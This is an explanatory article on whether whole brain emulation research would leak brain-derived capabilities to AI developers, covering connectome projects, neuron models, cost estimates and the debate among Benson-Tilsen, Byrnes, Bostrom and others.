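# Capability spillover from whole brain emulation research

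## Whole brain emulation, partial emulation and the state of the field

Whole brain emulation (WBE) means copying a particular brain into software closely enough that the software behaves as that brain would, over both short and long periods. Nobody has done this for any animal, even a worm with 302 neurons, but some researchers think the attempt is dangerous mainly because of its intermediate results. A project to copy a human brain would first produce models of single neurons, models of pieces of brain tissue and better scanning methods. Companies building artificial intelligence (AI) could use these long before anyone had copied a whole human brain, and the result might be AI with some of the brain's abilities and none of a human being's motives. This would be capability spillover, in which people building more capable AI use results that others produced for a different purpose.

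Spillover to AI was first seen as a benefit. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up the field's first roadmap after a workshop in Oxford, and they listed AI among the things that would benefit from partial results, as a reason to do the research. Others doubt that there is much to hope for or fear. The sceptical essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, for instance, argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with AI built for the purpose.

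### Neurons, synapses and what it takes to copy them

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells. When the combined signal is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a thin fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at synapses, junctions where a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres separates the cells. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion synapses. Much of the interest in emulation centres on the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which does a large share of the brain's perceiving, planning and learning.

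Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means something stricter than imitation. A brain in state x(t) at time t, given input I, moves to its next state by some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with its own state X and rule F *simulates* the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It *emulates* the brain only if F is the same rule as f, up to a relabelling of the states.

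No program could meet this standard if it were taken literally. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that two runs with slightly different starting conditions drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the program's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the most thorough recent survey of the field, uses the example of a diary to explain the distinction between emulating a brain and imitating a person's behaviour. A large language model trained on one person's diary may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information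 to reconstruct the brain that produced it.

Emulation research, unlike imitation, could matter to AI developers because emulating a brain requires recovering its mechanisms, which others can reuse. Sandberg and Bostrom thought, however, that a project could succeed without understanding what it copied. It would need a database of low-level detail and the local rules by which each part changes, but it would not need to know why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. If they are right, a project could finish without producing a theory of intelligence.

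### Record, map, build

An emulation project has three stages. In the first, researchers record activity in a living brain, either by inserting electrodes or by engineering the animal so that its neurons glow when active and filming them through a microscope.

The next step is to map the wiring, which requires a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses that join them.

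In the last stage, modellers build a computer model of the brain by writing equations for each neuron and connecting the neurons according to the map. The simplest equations treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, while more detailed ones follow the flow of ions through different parts of the cell. Both kinds contain adjustable numbers, or parameters, such as the strength of a synapse or the time a neuron needs to recover after firing. Modellers tune these until the activity in the model matches the recordings. Ideally, they also give the model a simulated body that provides sensory input and that the model can move.

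Most projects have too few recordings to tune their models well. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey, writes that even a simple digital neuron has hundreds of parameters or more, and a detailed one often has millions. With too few recordings, many different settings fit the data equally well, and the modeller cannot tell which of them matches the brain.

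### Responding and learning

A model of a brain needs two sorts of rule, and much of the dispute over spillover turns on which of them a project recovers. Forward dynamics are how neurons respond to their inputs over milliseconds to seconds, given their present state. Update rules are how neurons and synapses themselves change over minutes to days, which is what makes learning possible. (Sandberg and Bostrom use "update rules" differently, for whatever changes the brain's state from moment to moment.)

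A hobby project from September 2026 includes both forward dynamics and an update rule. Within days of the publication of a complete map of a male fruit fly's nervous system, the programmer Alex Wormuth had connected a simulation of it to the video game Doom. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* describes the setup. In the forward dynamics, each frame of the game becomes 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals to the model's light-sensing cells, activity spreads through the network, and the program translates the firing of certain neurons into commands to move, turn or shoot. The update rule applies when the player takes damage. The program then sends a pulse to two neurons that release dopamine, and the pulse changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections onto a single neuron in the fly's memory centre.

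Without the rule, the simulated fly would react to its thousandth fireball exactly as it did to its first. It would be a frozen emulation, one that can respond but not learn. Wormuth warns that even with the rule, there is no evidence yet that the model survives longer with practice, and an earlier version failed its tests for a conditioned reflex.

The map gave Wormuth little beyond the wiring. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* (2026), which covers the same project, points out that a connectome describes shape and connection but leaves out much of the cells' electrical and chemical behaviour. Electron microscope images reveal little about which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels sit in a membrane, and those molecules determine how strong the synapse is and how easily the neuron fires. The map therefore supplies only part of the forward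 dynamics. It reveals even less about the update rules, because it records a single moment and can't show how the synapses would have changed by the following week.

The standard evidence for this is the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986 but still cannot emulate the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. That seems right, but the worm does not show that emulation is hopeless, although critics sometimes claim it does. Nobody has yet had the data to fit a good worm model. As Schons explains, the worm is unusually hard to film. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and the best recordings catch about half of its neurons when researchers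 hold it still and fewer than a third when it moves freely.

The fruit fly shows how much of a brain's activity a model can reproduce from little more than its wiring. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole fly brain from its connectome, using very simple neurons and labelling each connection as excitatory or inhibitory. They fed simulated sugar signals to the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The resulting pattern matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model also reproduced a grooming circuit. However, the emulation was crude and frozen. Most of the virtual brain stayed silent throughout, and nothing in it learned.

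### Partial emulation and neuromorphic AI

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) is the fullest statement of the spillover worry. The essay argues that useful fragments of a brain will almost certainly run on computers well before a whole brain does. Benson-Tilsen calls these fragments partial brain emulations, a term that covers anything that embodies some of the features that make human brains powerful. A partial emulation need not speak, think or learn, so a very accurate long-term simulation of one neuron would qualify. Benson-Tilsen also applies the term to the methods, tools and other knowledge that someone could use to make a partial emulation, so a new way of imaging synapses could count even though it computes nothing.

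Benson-Tilsen is fairly sure that a project which ended in a true human emulation would have had dangerous capabilities at some earlier point, but much less sure which line of research would have produced them. The term is broad so that the first point can be argued without settling the second.

The wide definition also has a drawback, which Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, raised in the discussion under the essay. Byrnes agrees with the essay's main claim about projects that aim at a human emulation, but he would rather ask what a result is, what it enables and what people can learn from it than argue over whether it is a partial emulation. A wiring map of the regions that supply innate drives and a working account of how the cortex learns could both fall under the wide definition, yet Byrnes thinks the map would mainly help AI safety and the account of cortical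 learning would mainly help AI developers. His questions are therefore more useful to anyone deciding which project to fund. It is also more useful to define a partial emulation narrowly, as software that reproduces some part or aspect of a brain that contributes to its intelligence. This definition excludes microscopes and wiring maps.

Neuromorphic AI is built on principles taken from the brain without copying any individual brain. (Engineers also use "neuromorphic" for computer chips with a brain-like layout, a separate subject.) Suppose researchers worked out the rule by which synapses in the cortex change with experience. If they ran that rule inside a model of a mapped piece of cortex, they would have a partial emulation. If a company put the same rule into a network of its own design and trained it on its own data, it would have neuromorphic AI. The worry is about this second use.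 Today's language models are at most very distantly related to neuromorphic AI. Schons (2025) remarks in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that their "neural networks" have very little in common with brain tissue.

### Where the field stands

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even including neighbouring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. They count a model or recording as "whole brain" only if it covers at least 90 per cent of the neurons. By that standard, nobody has recorded a whole brain, neuron by neuron, in any species. The table combines their figures with those in Schons's guide and adds the 2026 fly map.

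| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, in about ten individuals | About 50% | Nervous system in a virtual body; crawls towards simulated chemicals, often inaccurately |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged several times; corrections under way in 2025 | 70–80%, about once a second | Visual reflexes, in a virtual fish and a swimming robot |
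| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain; 166,000 with the nerve cord | Complete for one female brain and for one male brain and nerve cord | About 1% | Whole brain with simple neurons; feeding and grooming, no learning |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | 1–2% | About 52,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | Close to 0% | All 86 billion neurons, with guessed wiring |

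The last row is probably the least informative, though it looks the most impressive. Jianfeng Feng's team at Fudan University in China ran its human-scale model on about 14,000 graphics processors, which took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. The team had no human connectome, so it estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of Feng's own head, which cannot resolve single cells. It gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has. The run was a good test of the computers, but the number of neurons simulated is a poor guide to how much of a brain a model captures.

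Schons's own standard for a biologically faithful emulation is much higher. It requires a verified map of every neuron, many cell types (including non-neuronal ones), connections that grow and disappear, neurons modelled in several compartments, interacting chemical signalling systems, millisecond timing and a virtual body. No existing model meets it. The survey's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), attributes this more to a shortage of good experimental data than to hardware or algorithms.

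That shortage is worse for recordings of living brains than for images of dead ones. Dead tissue can be preserved, so a laboratory can spend years imaging it, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no fundamental limit to mapping a mammal's brain. But physical constraints may rule out recording every neuron in a living mammal for the foreseeable future. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then apply what they learn to large brains.

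### What 2026 added

Two announcements about the fruit fly drew wide attention in 2026. On 3 September, Google Research, the Janelia Research Campus and their partners published the complete wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map so far. It covers more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, and checking it by hand took 44 person-years. The map is a real achievement, but it was already known before September. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* notes that it had circulated as a preprint, and the 2025 survey had included it. Publication did widen the use of the data, since the free licence let hobbyists start running simulations within the week.

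The other announcement came in March from Eon Systems, an American start-up that says it has joined a complete emulation of the fly brain to a virtual body. The simulated fly walks, rubs its forelegs together and drinks from a bowl. The evidence does not support the conclusion of co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, quoted in ITC.ua's *ШІ навпаки*, that the mouse is now a question of scale and not of kind. The brain model is essentially Shiu's from 2024, and Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body, when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared. The virtual body came from a project whose flies already walked and groomed under artificial controllers, so without the code for that link, outsiders cannot tell how much of the behaviour came from the brain model. In Vedomosti's *Ученые создали цифровую копию мозга насекомого* (2026),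 Vladimir Arkhipov, who heads a neurobiology laboratory at the Russian Academy of Sciences, also objected to the simplified neurons and pointed out that a mouse's behaviour is far more complex. There is also no complete wiring map of the mouse brain, and the fly model depended on having one. Eon nonetheless plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

### Costs and dates

Mapping has become far cheaper. In 2025 prices, the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects have cost about $100. Mouse neurons are larger and more tangled, and Schons's guide still estimates more than $1,000 for each. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that human correction alone would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks it would take $100 million and about five years, using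 physical swelling of tissue before imaging, protein labels that give neurons distinct colours, and better tracing software. No one has yet made these methods work together on anything close to a whole mouse brain, so his figure is more a target than a forecast. The McGovern Institute article reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years.

According to the survey's summary, full emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could come within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. The summary estimates the cost at $1 billion or more for a mouse and $10 billion or more for a human. The human figure is hard to reconcile with the summary's hoped-for mapping cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, because the human wiring map alone would then cost $86 billion.

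Schons expects a human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades, but he also warns in his guide that robust recordings from a whole mouse brain may not arrive until late this century, if ever. Both can be true only if researchers learn to work out what most neurons do without recording them. Any predicted date for a human emulation therefore depends largely on whether they can do this.

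AI developers have made progress without emulating brains. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in complexity theory that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). However, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task.

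## Why partial emulations are expected before whole ones

The prediction that useful pieces of a brain will run on computers well before a whole one rests on five premises.

1. A whole brain emulation needs many components, including neuron models, a wiring map, forward dynamics and update rules.
2. These components differ greatly in difficulty.
3. Progress on each one is gradual, so rough versions come before good ones.
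4. Some components are useful without the rest.
5. AI developers will use the components that help them.

If all five hold, AI developers will have working emulations of parts of a brain, or the principles behind them, before anyone emulates a whole human brain. How much earlier this would happen, and how much developers would gain, are separate questions.

### Which premises are empirical

The premise that an emulation needs many components is close to true by definition. A person's behaviour over weeks depends on memory, mood and skill as well as reflexes, and a program that lacked any of these would not count as a whole brain emulation. The other four premises are predictions about biology, the course of research and how companies will behave.

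There is good evidence that difficulty varies. Benson-Tilsen points out that some brain regions are easier to reach than others, some cell types are rare, and some structures repeat across the brain while others occur once. Brain processes also run on very different timescales. The field's record fits this, since mapping is far ahead of recording.

A toy calculation shows how uneven difficulty can make some components available years before a whole emulation. Suppose a project needs nine components, and each is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years, independently of the others. On average, the first arrives after 4 years and the last after 36, and the emulation can't be completed until the last arrives. But if only one of the nine is useful to AI developers, it arrives after 20 years on average and has a one in nine chance of arriving last.

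AI developers would probably most like to have the update rules, which are among the hardest components to recover and so could easily come late. If they come near the end, the gap between leak and emulation could be short. Benson-Tilsen still expects a gap, because a mind could become capable long before it became recognisably human, and a true emulation has to be both.

The premise about gradual progress is harder to judge. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), accepted that most technologies improve smoothly but thought emulation might be an exception. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, she compared developing emulation to stealing nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation keeps locked up nearby. Better lock-picking tools would yield no nanotechnology until the lock opened, and then a great deal at once. Another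 participant replied that brains are only partly like this, because research can fall anywhere between copying a brain in detail and studying it for useful principles.

The same discussion cites Nimbus, a real cipher that was broken suddenly. Its designer believed that nobody could break it with less work than trying all 2^128 keys. Within a year of its publication, an attack succeeded with 256 chosen messages and about 2^10 (roughly a thousand) steps.

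Benson-Tilsen considers a similar possibility for emulation, in which a project spends 95 per cent of its effort building a scanner, has no brain data during that time, and then gets everything at once. He thinks this is very unlikely. The history of brain mapping supports him on data, since researchers mapped the worm, the fly and a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex one after another. But data can accumulate steadily while their value to AI developers stays near zero and then jumps. Benson-Tilsen's impression is that little has passed from neuroscience to AI so far, so the record does not yet show the gradual progress his argument needs.

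The premise that some components are useful alone has the least evidence. One early critic argued that a model of a neuron is about as far from a brain-like AI as a transistor is from a conventional AI, so nearly all the work would remain. The reply was that evolution has already shaped neurons to produce intelligence, whereas transistors were not designed for that purpose, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect neurons. This is a reason to expect a neuron model to help somewhat, but it doesn't show that the model would help much.

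The two goals also require different kinds of knowledge. Eth (2017) writes in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that neuromorphic AI needs more conceptual understanding, while emulation needs more understanding of details. An emulation project could therefore collect details for years without finding the concepts a neuromorphic AI developer wants. Byrnes thinks the only dangerous components are those that show how a brain works out something new. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, so a component that captured only what an animal knows would add little.

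Some developers are already looking for algorithms in the brain, which suggests they would use what they found. Benson-Tilsen cites Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist describes the goal as discovering the brain's "core algorithm". But if emulations cannot compete with purpose-built AI, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts, companies may have no reason to adopt components of emulations.

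Benson-Tilsen argues that people who want an emulation to deal with the dangers of AI must think it could do something that AI cannot. If they are right, their project will put that ability into a computer before it finishes, and others could take it. If they are wrong, the project has little point. This argument is persuasive against anyone who values emulations for their intelligence. However, an emulation might be valuable because people could trust it, even if it were no more capable than the AI of its day. In that case, its parts might contain nothing that AI developers lacked.

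An argument that needs several premises is also less likely to hold than any one of them. *Superintelligence 27 pathways and enablers*, from the same reading group, warns that Bostrom's many detailed lines of reasoning about emulation may be brittle. Suppose it is certain that an emulation needs many components of uneven difficulty, and the other three premises are independent and each 80 per cent likely. The chance that all four hold is then about 51 per cent, which would still matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to fund a project.

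### How the argument developed

People worried about AI first took an interest in emulation because they thought it was the safer option. They usually compared it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as a human across most kinds of thinking. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer path to AGI.

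In 2011, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) set out the case for emulation and the spillover problem in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. They argued that a group with a four-year lead over its rivals could run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed and gain 4,000 years of thinking time to make AGI safe.

Salamon, who gave the talk, was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation has three main inputs: computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, which is needed to interpret the images. She said that hardware is hard to speed up from outside, but that money could speed up the other two, and that computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck. But progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI, and Salamon left open which of the two technologies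 would gain more.

Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit thought neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before whole brain emulation. Their best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, even though they put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14 per cent if AI built without copying a brain came first. Spillover was part of their case, but the deciding consideration was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence (intelligence far beyond any human's) sooner, which they thought would make a good outcome less likely.

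In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this problem technology coupling, meaning that developing one technology strongly tends to lead to another. This was a marked change of emphasis from 2008, when he and Sandberg listed progress in AI among the benefits of partial results. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that a cruder emulation with a distorted, human-like mind would probably come before a faithful one. Even before that, the effort would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI". He disliked that outcome because programmers could combine a few principles from biology into a working system without fully understanding what they had built.

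As Eth explains it, Bostrom concluded from this that even someone who thinks emulation is safer than AI designed from scratch might do better to promote AI designed from scratch, because promoting emulation could produce neuromorphic AI, the most dangerous of the three.

Eth agrees about the danger but is more hopeful about avoiding it. He plots the expected safety of an AI against its similarity to a human brain and gets a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first, because a more brain-like system is messier and harder to give chosen values. It then rises steeply as the system gets close to being a copy of a person, including human values. Eth would speed up emulation only in ways that make it more likely to arrive first without making neuromorphic AI more likely to arrive first.

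His candidate is the nanoscale neural probe, a device small enough to take measurements inside living brain tissue at a scale finer than a cell. Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without such probes, because much of the brain's information processing happens at that scale, so developing them should favour emulation over neuromorphic AI. I find this hard to accept as stated, 

because a probe that can measure a living synapse at work can also record how it changes with experience, and a neuromorphic developer would want exactly that information.

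In Benson-Tilsen's version, which is the starkest, solving approximately everything about emulation would be great, but solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be quite bad, and a project that makes real progress will most likely end in that range. The percentages are figures of speech, and nobody has a scale for measuring them. Eth's curve compares finished systems of different kinds, whereas Benson-Tilsen describes stages that a single project has to pass through, so the project cannot skip the dip. Benson-Tilsen also thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon. He worries more about research that pursues emulation as a goal, because it prioritises the results that would be dangerous.

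### What the odds would have to be

Whether a project is worth the risk depends on how often projects that get far enough to leak go on to finish. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a project has a 5 per cent chance of full success, a 45 per cent chance of partial success and a 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Full success brings a benefit of 100. A leak does harm of 10, and it happens with full success as well as partial success, because the useful pieces come first either way. The expected value is

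0.05 × (100 − 10) − 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 − 4.5 = 0.

If full success has a 2 per cent chance and partial success has a 48 per cent chance, the expected value falls to 0.02 × 90 − 0.48 × 10 = −3.

More generally, let p be the chance of full success, q the chance of partial success, B the benefit and H the harm from a leak. The expected value is pB − (p + q)H, which is positive only if p/(p + q), the share of leaking projects that finish, is greater than H/B. The chance of achieving nothing affects the size of the expected value but not its sign. The table shows how the expected value changes with the harm when the benefit is fixed at 100.

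| Chances of success | Harm of 3 | Harm of 10 | Harm of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% full, 45% partial | +3.5 | 0 | −10 |
| 2% full, 48% partial | +0.5 | −3 | −13 |

Nobody knows any of these quantities to within a factor of three, so the calculation cannot show whether emulation research is harmful or worthwhile. It does show what the two sides disagree about. Benson-Tilsen thinks finishing is unlikely and leaks are serious. Someone who thinks developers would gain almost nothing from partial results can support a project with a very small chance of success. The example also leaves out any benefits of partial success, though Byrnes thinks some wiring maps would help AI safety enough to be worth a small leak.

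The benefit also depends on timing, because an emulation that arrives after superintelligent AI can do little to make AI's arrival safer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that most of the value of investing now comes from one narrow scenario, in which emulations greatly reduce the risk from AI and a global moratorium on AI gives the technology time to mature. According to the essay, both conditions are unlikely.

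A moratorium would also raise the harm from a leak. One commenter under Benson-Tilsen's essay argued that leaks hardly matter, because without a ban on AI research companies will build superintelligence anyway, and under a ban they cannot use what leaks. Benson-Tilsen replied that a ban would be hard to maintain because people would keep discovering new algorithms, including through emulation research. His reply is convincing for a ban that restricts large computing projects but leaves theory and small experiments alone. Under such a ban, the benefit and the harm of emulation research would both be largest, so its supporters cannot count only the benefit.

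A leak would do much less harm if someone else had already released the same knowledge. Benson-Tilsen accepts that if Flourish or another group had worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms but not yet used them to build a dangerous AI, an emulation project could add little to the danger, and racing to finish an emulation might be worth trying.

### Copying without understanding

A project could escape this argument by copying a brain without learning how it works, since it might then have no principles to leak. Sandberg and Bostrom thought such copying possible in 2008, and Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that emulation would need very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory.

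Benson-Tilsen agrees that a brain could in principle be emulated without any understanding of intelligence, given a scanner that recorded its every atom and a computer that could simulate them all. But no such scanner exists, and he thinks a real project would have to build partial models, test them on small pieces of brain and use machine learning to fill gaps in the data. He admits that he gives little argument for this, but observes that people who think emulation is easier than it looks usually propose shortcuts that move away from pure copying.

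His better reply is that a method able to copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, probably much earlier. Other people could then copy such a piece and train it for their own purposes, even if the original project never did. This reply does not depend on how much the project understands, though it assumes that a small piece of cortex would be worth training.

Byrnes rejects copying without understanding for a different reason: the emulation would run far too slowly. He compares it to simulating a computer chip transistor by transistor. By his account, the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game Pong in real time that way, although any cheap device can run a program that follows the game's logic. He concludes that a practical emulation must capture the logic of the brain's algorithms.

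Byrnes's view partly supports Benson-Tilsen's argument and partly weakens it. If Byrnes is right, a successful project must learn how the brain computes, and that knowledge could leak. But a piece of brain copied without that understanding would be too slow to be of much use, so only research that uncovered the brain's algorithms would be dangerous.

The comparison leaves out a middle option, which is to replace each small group of transistors with the simple logical operation it performs. This simulation takes far less computation, and an engineer can build it without knowing what game the chip plays. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan depends on brains having a similar level, at which a modeller can ignore the underlying chemistry without needing a theory of the whole brain. Opinions differ on whether they do. Benson-Tilsen accepts that nobody will have to simulate every protein, but doubts that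 modellers can easily capture all the ways slow changes inside a cell alter its behaviour. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that an emulation would have to simulate the brain at the molecular level and is therefore infeasible.

Even if a convenient middle level exists, a project that replaces a neuron with something simpler needs an accurate account of what that neuron does, including how it changes. A model that captured this would already be a partial emulation. The project could therefore do without a theory of intelligence, but it would still produce parts that other people might reuse.

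Another proposal is to emulate a person's brain without its ability to learn. Supporters argue that fast electrical signals do all the important computing in a large brain, so a project could copy those without copying the slower molecular processes that govern learning. Benson-Tilsen thinks such an emulation might behave accurately for one second or thirty, but not for ten minutes, because it could not form new concepts or long-term memories. He guesses it would be about as useful as existing language models. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, and that if a purely electrical copy turned out to be both useful and fairly easy to make, a project could benefit from it without exposing how the brain learns.

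### From fly to mouse to primate

The commenter who thought leaks hardly mattered also objected that a sensible project would start with a fruit fly, not a human brain. It would then emulate a mouse and perhaps a small primate, checking its methods at each step. Brains share an evolutionary history, so researchers could find out in small animals whether a given molecular process matters, long before they emulated anything with human intelligence.

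One advantage of the proposal is that ordinary scientists can design and run tests comparing an emulated mouse with living mice. The commenter contrasts this with making AI safe, where it is hard to tell whether anyone is making progress, and with enhancing human intelligence biologically, where results take years to appear. He is also confident that an emulated mouse would not turn itself into a superintelligence, however long it ran, and thinks the same is mostly true of animals up to chimpanzees. He expects that researchers with a good chimpanzee emulation could probably go on to emulate a human without understanding anything more, though he says he has no evidence for this.

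Benson-Tilsen objects that other people could take the mouse emulation, or build their own by similar methods, enlarge its cortex many times over and train it as they train other AI systems. If that failed with a mouse, they could try again with the small primate and then with the chimpanzee. He finds it hard to believe that none of these would yield a powerful system. The project would have produced all three emulations before it reached a human.

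The commenter replied that copying a brain neuron by neuron would not necessarily reveal how intelligence works. Researchers can already inspect every activation inside a language model, and they still have no theory of intelligence. This is a fair point against the fear that emulation would give developers new principles, but a much weaker one against the fear that they would reuse the emulation itself, because developers routinely copy and retrain language models they do not understand. The commenter also expects a superintelligence developed from an emulated chimpanzee to be better disposed towards people than one made by enlarging today's language models. Benson-Tilsen answers that this would not stop someone from taking an earlier emulation and training it for other purposes.

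The species ladder is a sensible way to check quality, and it would give the public some warning that human emulation was coming. Once it reaches mammals, though, it makes spillover more likely, because each step is meant to produce a complete working brain that can learn. If Byrnes is right that the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, emulating flies and fish should reveal much less of it, because they have no mammalian cortex. A project could test much of its recording, mapping and modelling on those animals, then decide whether to go on to a mouse.

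## Models of single neurons

A model of one neuron is the smallest partial emulation a project would need, and neuroscientists have been building such models for decades. The route from these models into machine learning is unusually easy to follow because researchers published every step, from a detailed model of a rat neuron to scores on standard AI tests.

### Building a neuron model

An experimenter keeps a thin slice of brain tissue alive in a dish, seals a glass pipette onto a cell, injects small currents and records how the voltage across the cell's membrane responds. Dye from the pipette fills the cell, which lets the experimenter trace its branches under a microscope. The modeller then writes equations for the cell. A search program tries many values for the unknown parameters and keeps those that best reproduce the recordings, including the number, height and timing of the spikes.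 The finished model computes the cell's voltage over time from a list of incoming signals.

The simplest model in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I(t)

Here V is the voltage, t is time, V_rest is the voltage the cell returns to without input, and I(t) is the incoming current. The membrane's resistance R determines how far a given current moves the voltage, and the time constant τ determines how quickly the effect of an input fades. Whenever V reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets V.

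In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) used a version in which τ is 20 milliseconds and each excitatory input raises the voltage by 5 millivolts. If the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, four simultaneous inputs make the neuron fire, because they raise the voltage by 20 millivolts. If the inputs arrive 20 milliseconds apart, each contribution shrinks to 37 per cent of its size before the next input arrives, so the voltage peaks at about 7.8 millivolts above rest and the neuron does not fire.

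In this model the spike is just a rule that the modeller adds. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed how the membrane itself produces it, using measurements from the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Their equation is

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L).

C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge needed to change its voltage by one unit, and I is again the incoming current. The other three terms are currents through the membrane, carried by sodium (Na), by potassium (K) and by a general leak (L). Each g is a maximal conductance, which measures how easily the current flows when every channel of that kind is open. Each E is a reversal potential, the voltage at which that current stops and changes direction. m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each follows an equation of the form dn/dt = α(V)(1 − n) − β(V)n,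 where α and β are the rates at which closed gates open and open gates close at a given voltage.

These gates produce the spike. When an input raises V, m rises quickly and sodium flows in, which raises V further. Then h falls, which shuts off the sodium, while n rises and lets potassium flow out until the voltage drops back.

Both equations give the neuron a single voltage. A cortical neuron receives most of its inputs on dendrites, the branches extending from the cell body, and the voltage at the tip of a branch can differ greatly from the voltage at the cell body. A compartment model therefore divides the branches into segments and gives each segment its own membrane equation. It also adds a current g_jk(V_k − V_j) into segment j from each neighbouring segment k, where g_jk is the conductance between them.

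The number of segments varies with the model's purpose. *Linking canonical microcircuits and neuronal activity*, which models recordings from different layers of cortex, uses eight or nine segments for each pyramidal neuron (the cortex's main excitatory cell). Etay Hay and colleagues published a much more detailed model of a rat pyramidal neuron in 2011. It has 108 segments in its upper branches and 83 in its lower ones, according to *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*.

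Even the detailed models are frozen, because their conductances and branches stay as they were when the experimenter made the recording.

### How much one neuron computes

The units in most artificial neural networks are simpler than any of these models. Each multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), a review of what AI might learn from dendrites, calls such a unit a point neuron and states that modern AI relies on it almost exclusively.

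Dendrites can amplify their inputs as well as add them. Many excitatory synapses have NMDA receptors, channels that pass current only if the chemical signal glutamate has arrived and the nearby membrane is already partly excited. Several inputs that reach the same stretch of branch at about the same time can therefore set off a local surge, called an NMDA spike, which lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds and spreads about 30 micrometres. If the same inputs are scattered across the dendritic tree, they mostly add up.

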